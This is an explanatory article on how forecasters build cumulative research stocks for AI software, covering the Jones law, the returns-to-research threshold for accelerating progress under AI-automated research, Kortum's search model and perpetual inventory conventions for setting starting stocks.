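# Cumulative research input to AI software: how the stock is built and why its starting value matters

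## What is a cumulative research stock, and why do forecasts of AI progress use one?

A cumulative research stock is the total amount of research that people have put into a field up to a given date. Economists who study innovation compare this total with the field's progress to learn how much improvement extra research brings. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same method to AI software. Software here means nearly everything in an AI system except the hardware: the model's design, how developers train it, the data, and the tools that let it act.

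Forecasters are interested in the research stock because AI systems may one day do all the research that improves AI software. Better software would then amount to a larger research staff, which would improve the software further, and progress could keep accelerating. It could also slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on one number, the returns to research, which is often defined by comparing the growth of software with the growth of the research stock.

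### Flow and stock

The distance a car travels each year is a flow, measured per unit of time. Its odometer reading is a stock, the total distance the car has travelled since it left the factory. The stock doesn't fall in a year when the car isn't driven. If the odometer breaks and the owner has service records for only the last three years, they can add up the distance for those years but must guess the earlier distance to get the total.

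Research effort is usually measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the work of one researcher for one year. The research flow (I) is effort per unit of time, so a field with 1,000 full-time researchers has a flow of 1,000 researcher-years per year. The research stock (S) is all the effort up to a given date. If the field grows by 20% a year, to 1,200 and then 1,440 researchers, three years of work add 3,640 researcher-years to the stock. The proportional increase depends on how much effort came before, so the same 3,640 researcher-years would double a stock of 3,640 but add only 10% to a stock of 36,400.

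Research input can be measured in dollars instead of headcounts. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation by AI would affect the economy, uses dollars for software research, starting at $5 billion a year. It is also not obvious whose work to count. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring what research yields, uses chess programs as an example. One could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on software that plays games. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base.

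### What counts as a doubling of efficiency

The other side of the comparison is efficiency (A), which is how much a given amount of computation achieves. Efficiency doubles when the same result needs half the computation. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a convenient example. Its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024, and over that period the computation it needed to play at a given strength fell greatly. Its efficiency grew by the same factor as that computation fell.

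For AI in the narrower sense, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) draws on measurements by OpenAI. Training an image-recognition system to a fixed level of performance took one forty-fourth as much computation in 2019 as in 2012, so training efficiency doubled about every 16 months. OpenAI also found that the computation needed to run such a system fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so running efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The difference between training efficiency and running efficiency matters below.

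A single number for efficiency leaves out a lot. Some researchers fix a task and a passing score and track the computation needed to reach it, while others fit a statistical model to many systems and estimate an average. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory. A new method may save more computation in large systems than in small ones, and the computation needed to pass a narrow test may fall sharply while the amount needed to pass a broad one hardly changes.

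When an AI system can do something new, there is no earlier system to compare it with. Eth and Davidson count a new capability as one doubling of software if it raises the cognitive output of AI systems as much as doubling their efficiency would. They concede that this unit is unclear until AI can do all of AI research.

### The Jones law

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of an economy's productivity. Researchers have since applied it to particular technologies, among them computer chips, crops and medicine. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues it reads

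(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency as a proportion of its current level. This rate depends on how much research is going on now and how much progress researchers have already made.

The exponent β describes how fast further improvements get harder. With β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate the same staff can sustain. With β = 0.5, each doubling cuts it by about 29%. With β = 0, improvements don't get harder, and a constant staff produces exponential growth indefinitely.

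The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress responds to the amount of research effort at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only 41%, because people working in parallel duplicate work or wait for one another's results.

The remaining parameter, θ, is a scale factor that reflects the choice of units and the general productivity of the field. *GATE*, for example, assumes that efficiency grows by 70% a year at the starting level of spending, and solves the equation for the θ that makes this true. Changing θ makes the whole process faster or slower, but it cannot turn a process that slows down into one that speeds up.

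GATE uses this law for AI software. So does the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The returns to research (r) are the ratio λ/β. If research flow and efficiency both grow at constant rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Each doubling of research flow multiplies the right side by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel when efficiency doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research flow. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, r is one half, and research flow must double twice for efficiency to double once.

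### Why r = 1 is the threshold

The value r = 1 has no special importance as long as humans do the research. The number of researchers grows for separate reasons, such as investment and training, and a low r just means that progress takes more research. The value becomes important when AI does the research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which presents the survey by Erdil and colleagues for a wider audience, explains why.

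Let the amount of hardware be fixed at c, and let AI systems running on it do all the research. Research flow is then hardware times efficiency, I = cA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines do twice as much research. Putting this into the Jones law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Doublings therefore come faster and faster if λ is larger than β (r > 1), and more and more slowly if r < 1. If r = 1, they come at equal intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r > 1, the intervals shrink so fast that they add up to a finite time, and the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears physical limits.

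They also work through timings for two illustrative values of r, assuming λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress below the threshold decelerates, but it can still be fast when the deceleration begins. With r = 0.7, efficiency multiplies about thirtyfold in under a year.

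A lower λ reduces the contrast but doesn't change the threshold. If λ = 0.5, each doubling at r = 0.7 takes about 16% longer than the last, instead of 35% longer, and each doubling at r = 3 takes about 79% as long as the last.

One weak point in the argument is that AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and experiments use computation. Epoch AI warns that if better software does little to reduce the computation these experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for acceleration. This objection is serious because the scenario holds hardware fixed.

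The other weak point is that the equation needs running efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers fit on fixed hardware, whereas much of the available data is about training efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates, but they describe a case in which training efficiency would improve faster. If all progress took the form of smaller models with the same performance, a model half the size would need half the compute to run and a quarter of the compute to train, because it would also need only half the training data. Training efficiency would then double twice for each doubling of running efficiency, so an r estimated from training efficiency would be twice the correct value for running efficiency.

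### A toy model with papers

To illustrate the threshold, Eth and Davidson imagine a fixed set of machines running equally able AI researchers, each of which writes one paper a month. Papers are the only form of progress, and their only effect is to reduce the computing power needed to run each researcher. At the start, the machines can run one researcher. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same machines can run two researchers, and after the next doubling, four.

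What happens then depends on how many papers the later doublings need.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Slowing: papers | Slowing: months | Steady: papers | Steady: months | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases, even the one where progress accelerates. The staff doubles at each step, so progress speeds up whenever the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. In the accelerating case, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the steps together take eight months, at which point the toy model's efficiency becomes infinite.

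### From papers per doubling to a total

Real research does not arrive in such steps, so a measure that works at any date needs a different definition. Eth and Davidson therefore use the research stock, which includes all earlier work in the field. They define r as the number of times "software doubles for each time the cumulative work on software R ...". In the long run, this definition agrees with λ/β under conditions that follow from the Jones law.

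Forecasters give several reasons for expecting a fixed number of software doublings each time the research stock doubles. If people find the easier ideas first, later ideas take more and more work to find, while each one still improves software by some proportion of its current level. Manufacturing shows a similar pattern, known as the experience curve. Over several decades, the cost of solar panels and of transistors fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of the total number produced. In economies, too, research has grown exponentially while income per head has grown exponentially at a slower rate.

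None of this is strong evidence. Experience curves describe production, and people usually attribute them more to practice on the job than to research. If two quantities both grow exponentially, one will double a fixed number of times for each doubling of the other, whether or not one causes the other. Eth and Davidson call most of their support speculative or indirect, and say a mistake here could overturn their analysis. They still think the relationship is more plausible than the main alternatives.

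Even if the relationship holds, using it requires the total of all research to date. Suppose an observer of the accelerating case in the table counts only the papers listed there. The running totals are 2, 5 and 9.5. Between the first doubling of efficiency and the second, the total grows by a factor of 2.5, which is 1.32 doublings, so r appears to be 1/1.32, or 0.76. That value is on the slowing side of the threshold, although progress is accelerating. Now suppose that four papers already existed when the count began. The totals become 4, 6, 9 and 13.5, each 1.5 times the previous one, and r is 1.71 at every step.

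The table doesn't show those four papers, and the data on AI have the same gap. OpenAI's series for image recognition start in 2012 and end in 2017 or 2019. Epoch AI's estimates of training efficiency cover 2012 to 2022 for image recognition and 2012 to 2023 for language models. By 2012 researchers had been working on neural networks, the technique behind all of these systems, for more than half a century. The Stockfish series begins in 2013, but people were already writing chess programs in the 1950s.

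## When does efficiency per doubling of the stock equal the returns to research?

If the Jones law holds with λ = 1, efficiency doubles exactly r times for each doubling of the research stock, provided the stock starts from the right value, which the law determines. In the accelerating case of the toy model, that value is four papers, so adding four papers to the count gave the same r at every step.

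### Integrating the Jones law

Erdil and colleagues solve the law in a few lines. They start from

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Multiplying both sides by A^β puts everything about efficiency on the left and everything about research on the right:

A^(β−1) (dA/dt) = θ I^λ

The left side is the rate at which A^β/β rises over time. Adding up both sides from a date t1 to a later date t2, and multiplying by β, gives

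A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

where the integral runs from t1 to t2. With λ = 1, the integral is simply the number of researcher-years between the two dates.

So a researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β whatever the level of efficiency. With β = 1, it adds the same amount to efficiency, which is a smaller percentage as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5, it adds the same amount to the square root of efficiency. The solution needs β to be above zero, because with β = 0 a researcher-year always raises efficiency by the same percentage, and there is no fixed number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of the stock.

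### The starting stock that the law implies

The integrated law describes only the change in A^β. To get the level, it has to include efficiency at the first date, A0. A convenient way to do this is to express A0^β as an amount of research, S0 = A0^β/(βθ). The law then becomes

A^β = βθ (S0 + ∫ I^λ dt)

with the integral now running from the first date of the data. The quantity in brackets is a research stock, and efficiency is proportional to that stock raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of the stock therefore brings 1/β doublings of efficiency, which is r when λ = 1.

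Nobody can observe θ, but the growth rate of efficiency at the first date can replace it. If that growth rate is g_A and the research flow is I0, the Jones law gives g_A = θ A0^(−β) I0^λ, and so

S0 = I0^λ / (β g_A)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers when the data begin, efficiency is growing at 20% a year, and λ = 1. The starting stock is then 10,000 researcher-years if β = 0.5, 5,000 if β = 1, and 2,500 if β = 2. This makes β awkward to estimate, because the estimate requires a starting stock that itself depends on β.

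The toy model has the same feature. All three of its cases begin with one AI researcher and need two papers for the first doubling, but the starting stock is four papers in the accelerating case, two in the steady case and one in the slowing case. Each starting stock comes from extending the case's pattern backwards. In the accelerating case, every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so the doublings before the first one would have needed 1.33 papers, 0.89, 0.59 and so on, which add up to four. In the slowing case, the earlier doublings would have needed 0.67 papers, 0.22, 0.07 and so on, which add up to one.

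The starting stock is therefore the research effort that would have raised efficiency from zero to its first recorded level if the same law had always applied. Erdil and colleagues think few fields have followed one law throughout their history. Even a correct count of every researcher-year spent on neural networks since the 1950s could give the wrong starting stock, because the early work may have followed a different law, or none.

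The problem shrinks if the data cover enough progress. At any later date, the starting stock makes up a share (A0/A)^β of the total. For that share to fall to a tenth, efficiency must rise tenfold if β = 1, a hundredfold if β = 0.5 and ten thousandfold if β = 0.25. In OpenAI's image-recognition series, training efficiency rose 44-fold, which would bring the share below a tenth at β = 1. At β = 0.5, the starting stock would still be 15% of the total in the last year. Erdil and colleagues suggest measuring from a reference date so early that A^β was very small compared with its later values, but they say it is hard to know which dates are early enough without knowing β.

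### When researchers duplicate each other's work

The stock in the integrated law is a sum of I^λ, so when λ is below 1, the same total effort adds less to the stock if it is concentrated in a shorter time. For example, 100 researchers working for four years and 400 researchers working for one year both put in 400 researcher-years. With λ = 0.5, the 100 researchers add 4 × √100 = 40 to this stock, while the 400 researchers add only √400 = 20.

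Efficiency still doubles 1/β times for each doubling of the weighted stock. But forecasters usually add up plain effort, and the number of doublings per doubling of plain effort depends on how the staff has changed over time. Take β = λ = 0.5, so that r = 1 and efficiency is proportional to the square of the weighted stock:

- With a constant staff, both totals eventually grow in proportion to time. When plain effort doubles, so does the weighted stock, and efficiency quadruples. That is two doublings.
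- With a staff that grows by the same number of people each year, a doubling of plain effort brings 1.5 doublings of efficiency.
- With an exponentially growing staff, the flow doubles whenever plain effort doubles. The weighted stock rises by a factor of √2, and efficiency doubles once.

These figures hold in the long run, once the starting stock is a negligible part of the total. Only exponential growth gives the correct r of 1. The researchers are equally productive in all three cases, so a forecaster who measured two doublings of efficiency per doubling of the stock in a field with a constant staff would be wrong to expect the same in a field whose staff was growing quickly.

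Eth and Davidson's timings for an acceleration ignore duplication, and their definition of r uses plain cumulative work, so it matters whether plain effort still gives the right threshold when AI does all the research on fixed hardware. In that case research flow is I = cA, so plain effort accumulates at the rate cA while efficiency rises at the rate θc^λ A^(1+λ−β). Dividing the second rate by the first shows that each unit of plain effort raises efficiency by an amount proportional to A^(λ−β). Integrating gives 1/(1 + β − λ) doublings of efficiency per doubling of plain effort in the long run.

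This number is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the threshold is unchanged, but its size differs from r. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2, but a doubling of plain effort brings 1.33 doublings of efficiency. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5, but a doubling of plain effort brings 0.67 doublings. Using plain effort puts the field on the correct side of the threshold in both cases, but makes it look closer to the threshold than it is.

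### The growth-rate ratio

There is a shortcut that seems to avoid the stock altogether. Under balanced growth, efficiency grows at a constant rate g_A and research flow at a constant rate g_I. The right side of the Jones law is then constant, which requires λ g_I = β g_A, or

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If efficiency grows at 40% a year and the number of researchers at 20%, r is 2. Calculating r this way requires only the two growth rates, so no historical data is needed.

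But balanced growth assumes a particular history of research. If the research flow has always grown at a rate g and is now I, the stock of past research is I/g. A field with 1,000 researchers, growing at 20% a year, would have a stock of 5,000 researcher-years. Since the stock is I/g at every date, it grows at the same rate as the flow.

Without that history they grow at different rates. The growth rate of the stock is always I/S, this year's effort divided by all the effort so far, and this equals g only if S is I/g. The table follows a field that begins with 1,000 researchers and whose flow grows at 20% a year throughout. (The rate compounds continuously, so the flow rises by 22% from one year to the next.)

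| Starting stock (researcher-years) | Growth of stock at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 19% |

The third field might be an old one that has recently become popular. Its staff is growing quickly, but decades of earlier work make the stock slow to respond. The first might be a new field with almost no earlier work. Both approach 20% as recent effort outweighs the starting stock, which takes about two decades in the old field.

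With λ = 1, efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of the stock, so dividing efficiency growth by growth in the flow gives r only when stock and flow grow at the same rate. Suppose the true r in the old field is 1.2. After ten years, its stock is growing at 14% and its efficiency at about 17%. Dividing 17% by the 20% growth in staff gives 0.85, which is below the threshold even though the true r is above it.

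Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio can also work outside balanced growth. If research effort always rises, the r that fits the data approaches the ratio of the average growth rates as the assumed λ increases. This happens because a large λ gives overwhelming weight to the years with the most researchers, which in a growing field are the latest ones. The result helps little with AI software, because a large λ means that doubling the staff far more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated work makes the pace less than double. Erdil and colleagues treat the ratio as a back-of-the-envelope method and warn that it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more.

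### Kortum's search model

The algebra shows that a stock follows from the Jones law, but it doesn't explain why past effort should matter in this way. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), by the economist Samuel Kortum, offers an explanation by treating research as a search in which only the best discovery so far is in use. Kortum used this model to account for US data from the decades after the 1950s, when the number of industrial researchers rose sharply while the number of patents stayed roughly constant. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), works through the steps.

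Each researcher has ideas at a steady average rate, and each idea's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. An idea is worth patenting only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The second idea has a one in two chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance, so a steady flow of patents requires ever more researchers. More precisely, the rate of patenting is proportional to the growth rate of the research stock.

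The effect on productivity depends on how much each record improves on the last. Kortum assumes that quality follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level x falls as a power of x, so a new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, however good the old one was. Kortum proves that no other distribution has this property. Productivity's growth rate is then proportional to the research stock's growth rate, as forecasters assume for AI software.

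Charles Jones, who proposed the Jones law, later published a shorter derivation of the result in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). It starts from the fact that after K draws, the chance that the next one is a record is roughly 1/K. If the chance of a draw above x is x^(−β), the best draw Z must satisfy Z^(−β) ≈ 1/K, so Z ≈ K^(1/β). This is the integrated Jones law with λ = 1, where K is the research stock and Z is efficiency. The exponent β is higher when excellent ideas are rarer. With β = 2, it takes four times as many draws to double the best one, while with β = 0.5, twice as many draws quadruple it.

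In this model, the stock should be a plain sum of past research effort, because every draw has the same chance of being excellent whenever it takes place, and a technique remains usable forever once found. The power law is only an approximation that becomes accurate when the stock is large. Kortum starts the search with no past research and gives every product a quality of one at that point, whereas the power law would put quality at zero.

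Economists were estimating this relationship between productivity and a research stock well before Kortum explained it with a model of search. He reports that their estimates of the exponent were generally below 0.1. At 0.1, productivity doubles once for every thousandfold increase in the research stock. Those estimates are for industrial productivity, and the exponent for AI software could be very different.

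### Is the number of doublings really fixed?

Jones doubts that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. Many familiar distributions, including the normal, have much thinner tails, so extreme values are far rarer. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of K draws grows only with the logarithm of K. Doubling the draws from 1,000 to 2,000 improves the best by about 10%, but doubling them from one million to two million improves it by only 5%. Each doubling of the stock would then produce fewer doublings of efficiency than the one before.

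Jones's own solution treats ideas as combinations of ingredients, like recipes. N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients people have tried, even though the tail is thin. If each researcher-year adds the same number of ingredients, efficiency again doubles a fixed number of times per doubling of cumulative research. A thin tail therefore weakens Kortum's argument for the cumulative form but doesn't necessarily rule the form out.

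Kortum's model predicts that the flow of valuable ideas stays constant while the economy grows steadily, whereas Jones's predicts that it rises exponentially. Jones finds that yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially. Kortum cites data showing little trend in patent applications by Americans from the 1920s onwards, but he leaves out foreign inventors and acknowledges that total US patents did rise. Patent counts also change when the law changes, so this evidence favours Jones's model only modestly.

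Another objection is that researchers learn where to look. *Innovation as a search process*, a draft textbook section on Kortum's model, points out that people who know the latest technology don't keep searching the same old possibilities. It assumes that the worst idea anyone might now have improves in step with the best existing one. A constant staff then produces exponential growth, which corresponds to β = 0. The research stock takes ever longer to double while efficiency doubles at regular intervals, so the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of the stock rises without limit. If the possibilities improve more slowly than the best technology, β stays above zero but is lower than it would be without learning. Kortum's 1994 version omits this learning for simplicity, and he suggests it as a topic for later work.

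Eth and Davidson defend the cumulative form for AI software in an appendix, partly with an argument that doesn't involve random draws. Suppose a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, with about as many needing 10 to 20 researcher-years as 100 to 200. If people solve the easier ones first, each doubling of total effort solves roughly the same number of additional problems. If each solution also improves software by a similar percentage, efficiency doubles a fixed number of times per doubling of total effort. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the spread of difficulties, which nobody has measured for AI.

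The exponential trends cited from economies and from AI support the Jones law over theories in which more researchers always mean faster growth. But these trends can't show that plain cumulative effort is the right measure, because the flow, the plain stock and the weighted stock all fit them equally well. The three measures diverge only when the growth of research speeds up or slows down, as it would if AI took over the work.

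*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a research stock. Its model makes the pace of progress depend on current research and the current level of efficiency, as the Jones law does, but doesn't assume that λ and β are constant. One reason they might change is that AI systems could become better at research while computing power for experiments stayed scarce.

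The integration assumes that β and λ are constant. If only β changes as efficiency rises, efficiency still depends on the weighted stock, but the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of that stock varies. If λ also changes with efficiency, no total of past effort is enough to determine efficiency, because the timing of that effort matters too. Two fields could then have the same starting point and the same number of researcher-years behind them, yet reach different levels of efficiency.

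## How is the stock built from yearly data and given a starting value?

Economists build research stocks with the perpetual inventory method, which resembles the running record of a warehouse. Each year's balance is the previous balance, minus whatever has spoiled, plus the new deliveries:

S(t) = (1 − δ) S(t−1) + I(t)

Here S(t) is the stock at the end of year t and I(t) is the research done during that year. The depreciation rate δ is the share of the old stock that loses its value each year. With δ = 0, the method simply adds each year's research to the stock. With δ = 15%, a researcher-year counts in full at the end of the year it is done, 85% a year later and 20% ten years later.

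*A Schumpeter-inspired Approach to the Construction of R&D Capital Stocks* (Bitzer and Stephan, 2002) traces the method to the measurement of physical capital, such as machines. In the late 1950s, Zvi Griliches became one of the first economists to estimate how research and development (R&D) affects productivity, which required a similar way to measure research.

The rule needs a starting value, S(0), which yearly data don't supply. The Jones law implies one, but calculating it requires β, which forecasters usually don't know, so in practice they make an assumption about the past.

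### What counts as a year's research

Anyone who measures research in dollars must first remove inflation. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009), a survey of half a century of R&D studies, reports that the choice of price index has made little difference. The choice could matter more in a field where researchers' pay rose much faster than other prices.

Adding up yearly figures also assumes that twice as much research in a year adds twice as much to the stock. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, notes that this rules out diminishing returns within the year. In the Jones law, this assumption corresponds to λ = 1.

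Research also takes time to have an effect. A project may last more than a year, the firm must then decide to use the result, and customers may adopt it slowly. A firm has many projects at different stages, so Griliches expects the effect of a year's research to rise and then fall in a rough bell shape. The perpetual inventory rule instead gives the newest research the most weight. Measured delays vary widely. Hall and colleagues report that Mansfield and his co-authors found a median lag of about three years from R&D to innovation, while Adams found that a 20-year lag best explained productivity growth.

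As a shortcut, researchers often compare this year's output with an earlier year's stock. Bitzer and Stephan use the previous year's stock for manufacturing industries in 12 countries, and report that without the lag an industry's own R&D had no statistically significant effect. If the stock grows at a constant rate, a lag shrinks it by the same factor at every date and leaves its growth rate unchanged. If its growth is speeding up or slowing down, the lag changes which year's growth the forecaster compares with a given improvement in efficiency.

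### Five ways to set the starting stock

Suppose a field's research flow is 100 researcher-years per year when the data begin, and grows continuously at 20% a year. Because the flow rises within each year, the field does 111 researcher-years of work in the first year, then 135, 165, 202 and 246 in the next four.

Setting the **starting stock to zero** assumes that earlier research didn't exist or was worthless. Griliches (1980), in *Returns to Research and Development Expenditures in the Private Sector*, reports that he and Minasian had made this assumption in earlier work, where they added up R&D over the available years without depreciation. The assumption is correct for a field that began in the first year of the data, but in any older field it makes the stock grow too fast at first. A growth rate from zero is also undefined, so the comparison with efficiency can only begin later, for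 instance at the end of the first year, when the stock equals that year's research.

Setting the starting stock to 100, the same as the first year's flow, assumes that all earlier research adds up to one year's work at that year's pace. For that to be true, the flow must have been growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, or by a factor of about 2.7 every year. That might describe a field in its first few years, but probably not one with decades of research behind it.

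**The steady-state formula.** The usual method assumes that research had always grown at some constant rate g. If the flow in the first recorded year is I(1), the flow a year earlier was I(1)/(1 + g), and the flow a year before that was I(1)/(1 + g)², of which a share 1 − δ survives. Continuing backwards for ever gives a geometric sum:

S(0) = [I(1)/(1 + g)] × (1 + x + x² + …), where x = (1 − δ)/(1 + g)

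The sum in the second bracket is 1/(1 − x), and the expression simplifies to

S(0) = I(1)/(g + δ)

If research and depreciation run continuously, an integral of the same form replaces the sum, and the first flow is the rate of research at the first date. In the example, the starting stock is 100/0.20 = 500 without depreciation and 100/0.35 ≈ 286 with δ = 15%.

The g in the formula is the growth rate before the data begin, which nobody has observed. If the field had been growing at 10% a year and sped up to 20% just as the data began, the starting stock without depreciation would be 1,000. The guess matters less with depreciation, because older research counts for less. With δ = 15%, lowering the past growth rate from 20% to 10% raises the starting stock only from 286 to 400.

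The formula also multiplies any error in the first flow. If research in the first year were 20% above its trend, the starting stock would be 20% too high.

The result is also easy to assign to the wrong date. In the derivation, S(0) is the stock before the first year's research. Hall and colleagues give an approximation that sets the stock in a given year equal to that year's flow divided by g + δ. Under the yearly rule, the exact stock at the end of that year is larger by a factor of 1 + g. The difference is small at the 3% to 5% growth rates that economists often assume. In the example, the flow grows by 22% a year, so a forecaster who assigned 500 to the end of the first year would be 18% below the correct figure of 611.

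Some economists have assumed a steady state without calculating a stock. According to Griliches, Mansfield reasoned that R&D had been growing rapidly, so the stock must have been growing just as rapidly. Griliches's records for 883 large American companies covered only 1957 to 1965, so he used the growth of R&D spending in place of the growth of the stock. The growth-rate ratio that forecasters use for AI depends on the same assumption.

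Older records can replace part of the assumption behind the starting value with evidence, if they count the same kind of work as the later data. Where there are no records, one can extend the known series backwards for a limited time. In *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, Griliches and Mairesse (1984) had R&D figures from 1958 onwards and estimated each firm's spending back to 1948. They used the firm's own growth rate from 1958 to 1963, adjusted towards its industry's average to reduce the influence of a few unusual years.

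Adding ten earlier years of data recovers part of the research done before the series began, and the share recovered depends on growth and depreciation. In the example, if research had always grown at 20% a year, the ten years would recover 432 of the 500 earlier researcher-years. At 10% growth, they would recover only 632 of 1,000. With 20% growth and 15% depreciation, they would recover 97% of the surviving stock.

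**Estimation.** The last option is to estimate the starting stock, S0, from the efficiency data. If λ = 1, the integrated Jones law makes efficiency proportional to (S0 + R)^r, where R is all the research since the first date. A forecaster can find the values of S0 and r that best fit the measurements. This requires no assumption about how fast research grew before the first date, but it requires the law to hold with the same r throughout the data.

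The information about S0 comes from changes in the pace of progress. Without depreciation, efficiency in the example grows at a steady rate only if the stock starts at 500. If the stock starts at 1,000, its growth rises from 10% to 14.6% over five years, and efficiency growth should rise by nearly half. If it starts below 500, efficiency growth should slow. Such changes may be hard to detect in noisy data. Griliches and Mairesse hoped to estimate a related unknown, the weight of each past year's R&D, from 133 firms over twelve years, but found their data too uninformative.

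### Building the example by hand

Each year's stock is what remains of the previous year's stock plus that year's research input. With no depreciation and a starting stock of 500, the stock is 500 + 111 = 611 after one year and 611 + 135 = 746 after two. With 15% depreciation and a starting stock of 286, 85% of 286, or 243, remains after the first year, and adding 111 makes 354. In the second year, 85% of 354, or 301, remains, and adding 135 makes 436.

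| End of year | Research during the year | From 0, δ = 0 | From 100, δ = 0 | From 500, δ = 0 | From 1,000, δ = 0 | From 286, δ = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 286 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 211 | 611 | 1,111 | 354 |
| 2 | 135 | 246 | 346 | 746 | 1,246 | 436 |
| 3 | 165 | 411 | 511 | 911 | 1,411 | 536 |
| 4 | 202 | 613 | 713 | 1,113 | 1,613 | 657 |
| 5 | 246 | 859 | 959 | 1,359 | 1,859 | 805 |

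All four columns use the same yearly additions of research and no depreciation, but their stocks grow at different rates because they start at different values. Over five years, the stock doubles 3.3 times if it starts at 100, 1.4 times if it starts at 500, and 0.9 times if it starts at 1,000. The estimated r therefore also depends on the starting value.

The last column ends slightly high because its starting stock of 286 assumes continuous depreciation, while the yearly rule leaves new research at full value until the following year. With continuous depreciation throughout, the final stock would be 777 instead of 805. This 4% gap is small compared with the gaps between the other columns, but it is easy to avoid by using the yearly formula with yearly data.

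### The conventions of R&D accounting

Most economists who build R&D stocks use the steady-state formula. Hall and colleagues describe several sources for the growth rate it requires. Some researchers use the growth of R&D in their own data, others use the growth of output or physical capital, and others assume 3% or 5%.

Most researchers use a depreciation rate of 15% a year, which Griliches settled on in his early work. They have kept it largely because several groups tried rates between about 8% and 25% and found that their estimates barely changed. The choice of rate therefore matters little for those estimates, but this is weak evidence that research loses 15% of its value each year.

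These conventions give a starting stock of 5.6 times the first flow at 3% growth and 5 times at 5%. Bitzer and Stephan assume 2.5% growth and 10% depreciation, which gives a starting stock of 8 times the first flow. They chose 10% because most studies used something similar, and depreciation rates of 5%, 15% and 20% didn't change their results significantly.

In the example, 5% growth and 15% depreciation give a starting stock of 500, the same as 20% growth and no depreciation. The formula depends only on the sum of the two rates, so very different histories can produce the same starting stock. After one year, however, the stock is 536 with depreciation and 611 without it.

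Economists have had good reasons not to worry much about the starting stock. Many of their studies compare firms. If growth and depreciation are similar across firms, a wrong rate makes every firm's stock too large or too small by about the same factor, so the comparisons still hold. Depreciation also shrinks the error over time. Griliches and Mairesse set their starting stocks at 1958 but began their analysis in 1966, by which time 15% depreciation would have left about 27% of the 1958 stock.

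Griliches and Mairesse also tested the assumption with a version of the stock that ignored all R&D more than eight years old, which removed everything before 1958. Comparisons between firms hardly changed. When they followed each firm through time, the estimated effect of a 1% larger research stock on output fell from 0.15% to 0.12% with 15% depreciation, and from 0.17% to 0.11% with none. These estimates assume that doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output. The test exaggerates the role of the starting stock because it also discards later research as it ages. Griliches and Mairesse concluded that starting conditions mattered "very slightly". That fits their comparisons between firms but understates the change in the version without depreciation, where the estimate fell by more than a third.

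Hall and Mairesse (1995), in *Exploring the Relationship Between R&D and Productivity in French Manufacturing Firms*, reached a similar result with French data from the 1980s. A longer record of R&D helped predict which firms' productivity would grow, while the depreciation rate made little difference.

Studies of whole countries also use this kind of stock. Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, compared 22 countries' productivity with their own R&D stocks and those of their trading partners, and found that both had large effects. A forecaster of AI software usually has no set of countries or firms to compare, and must follow one field through time.

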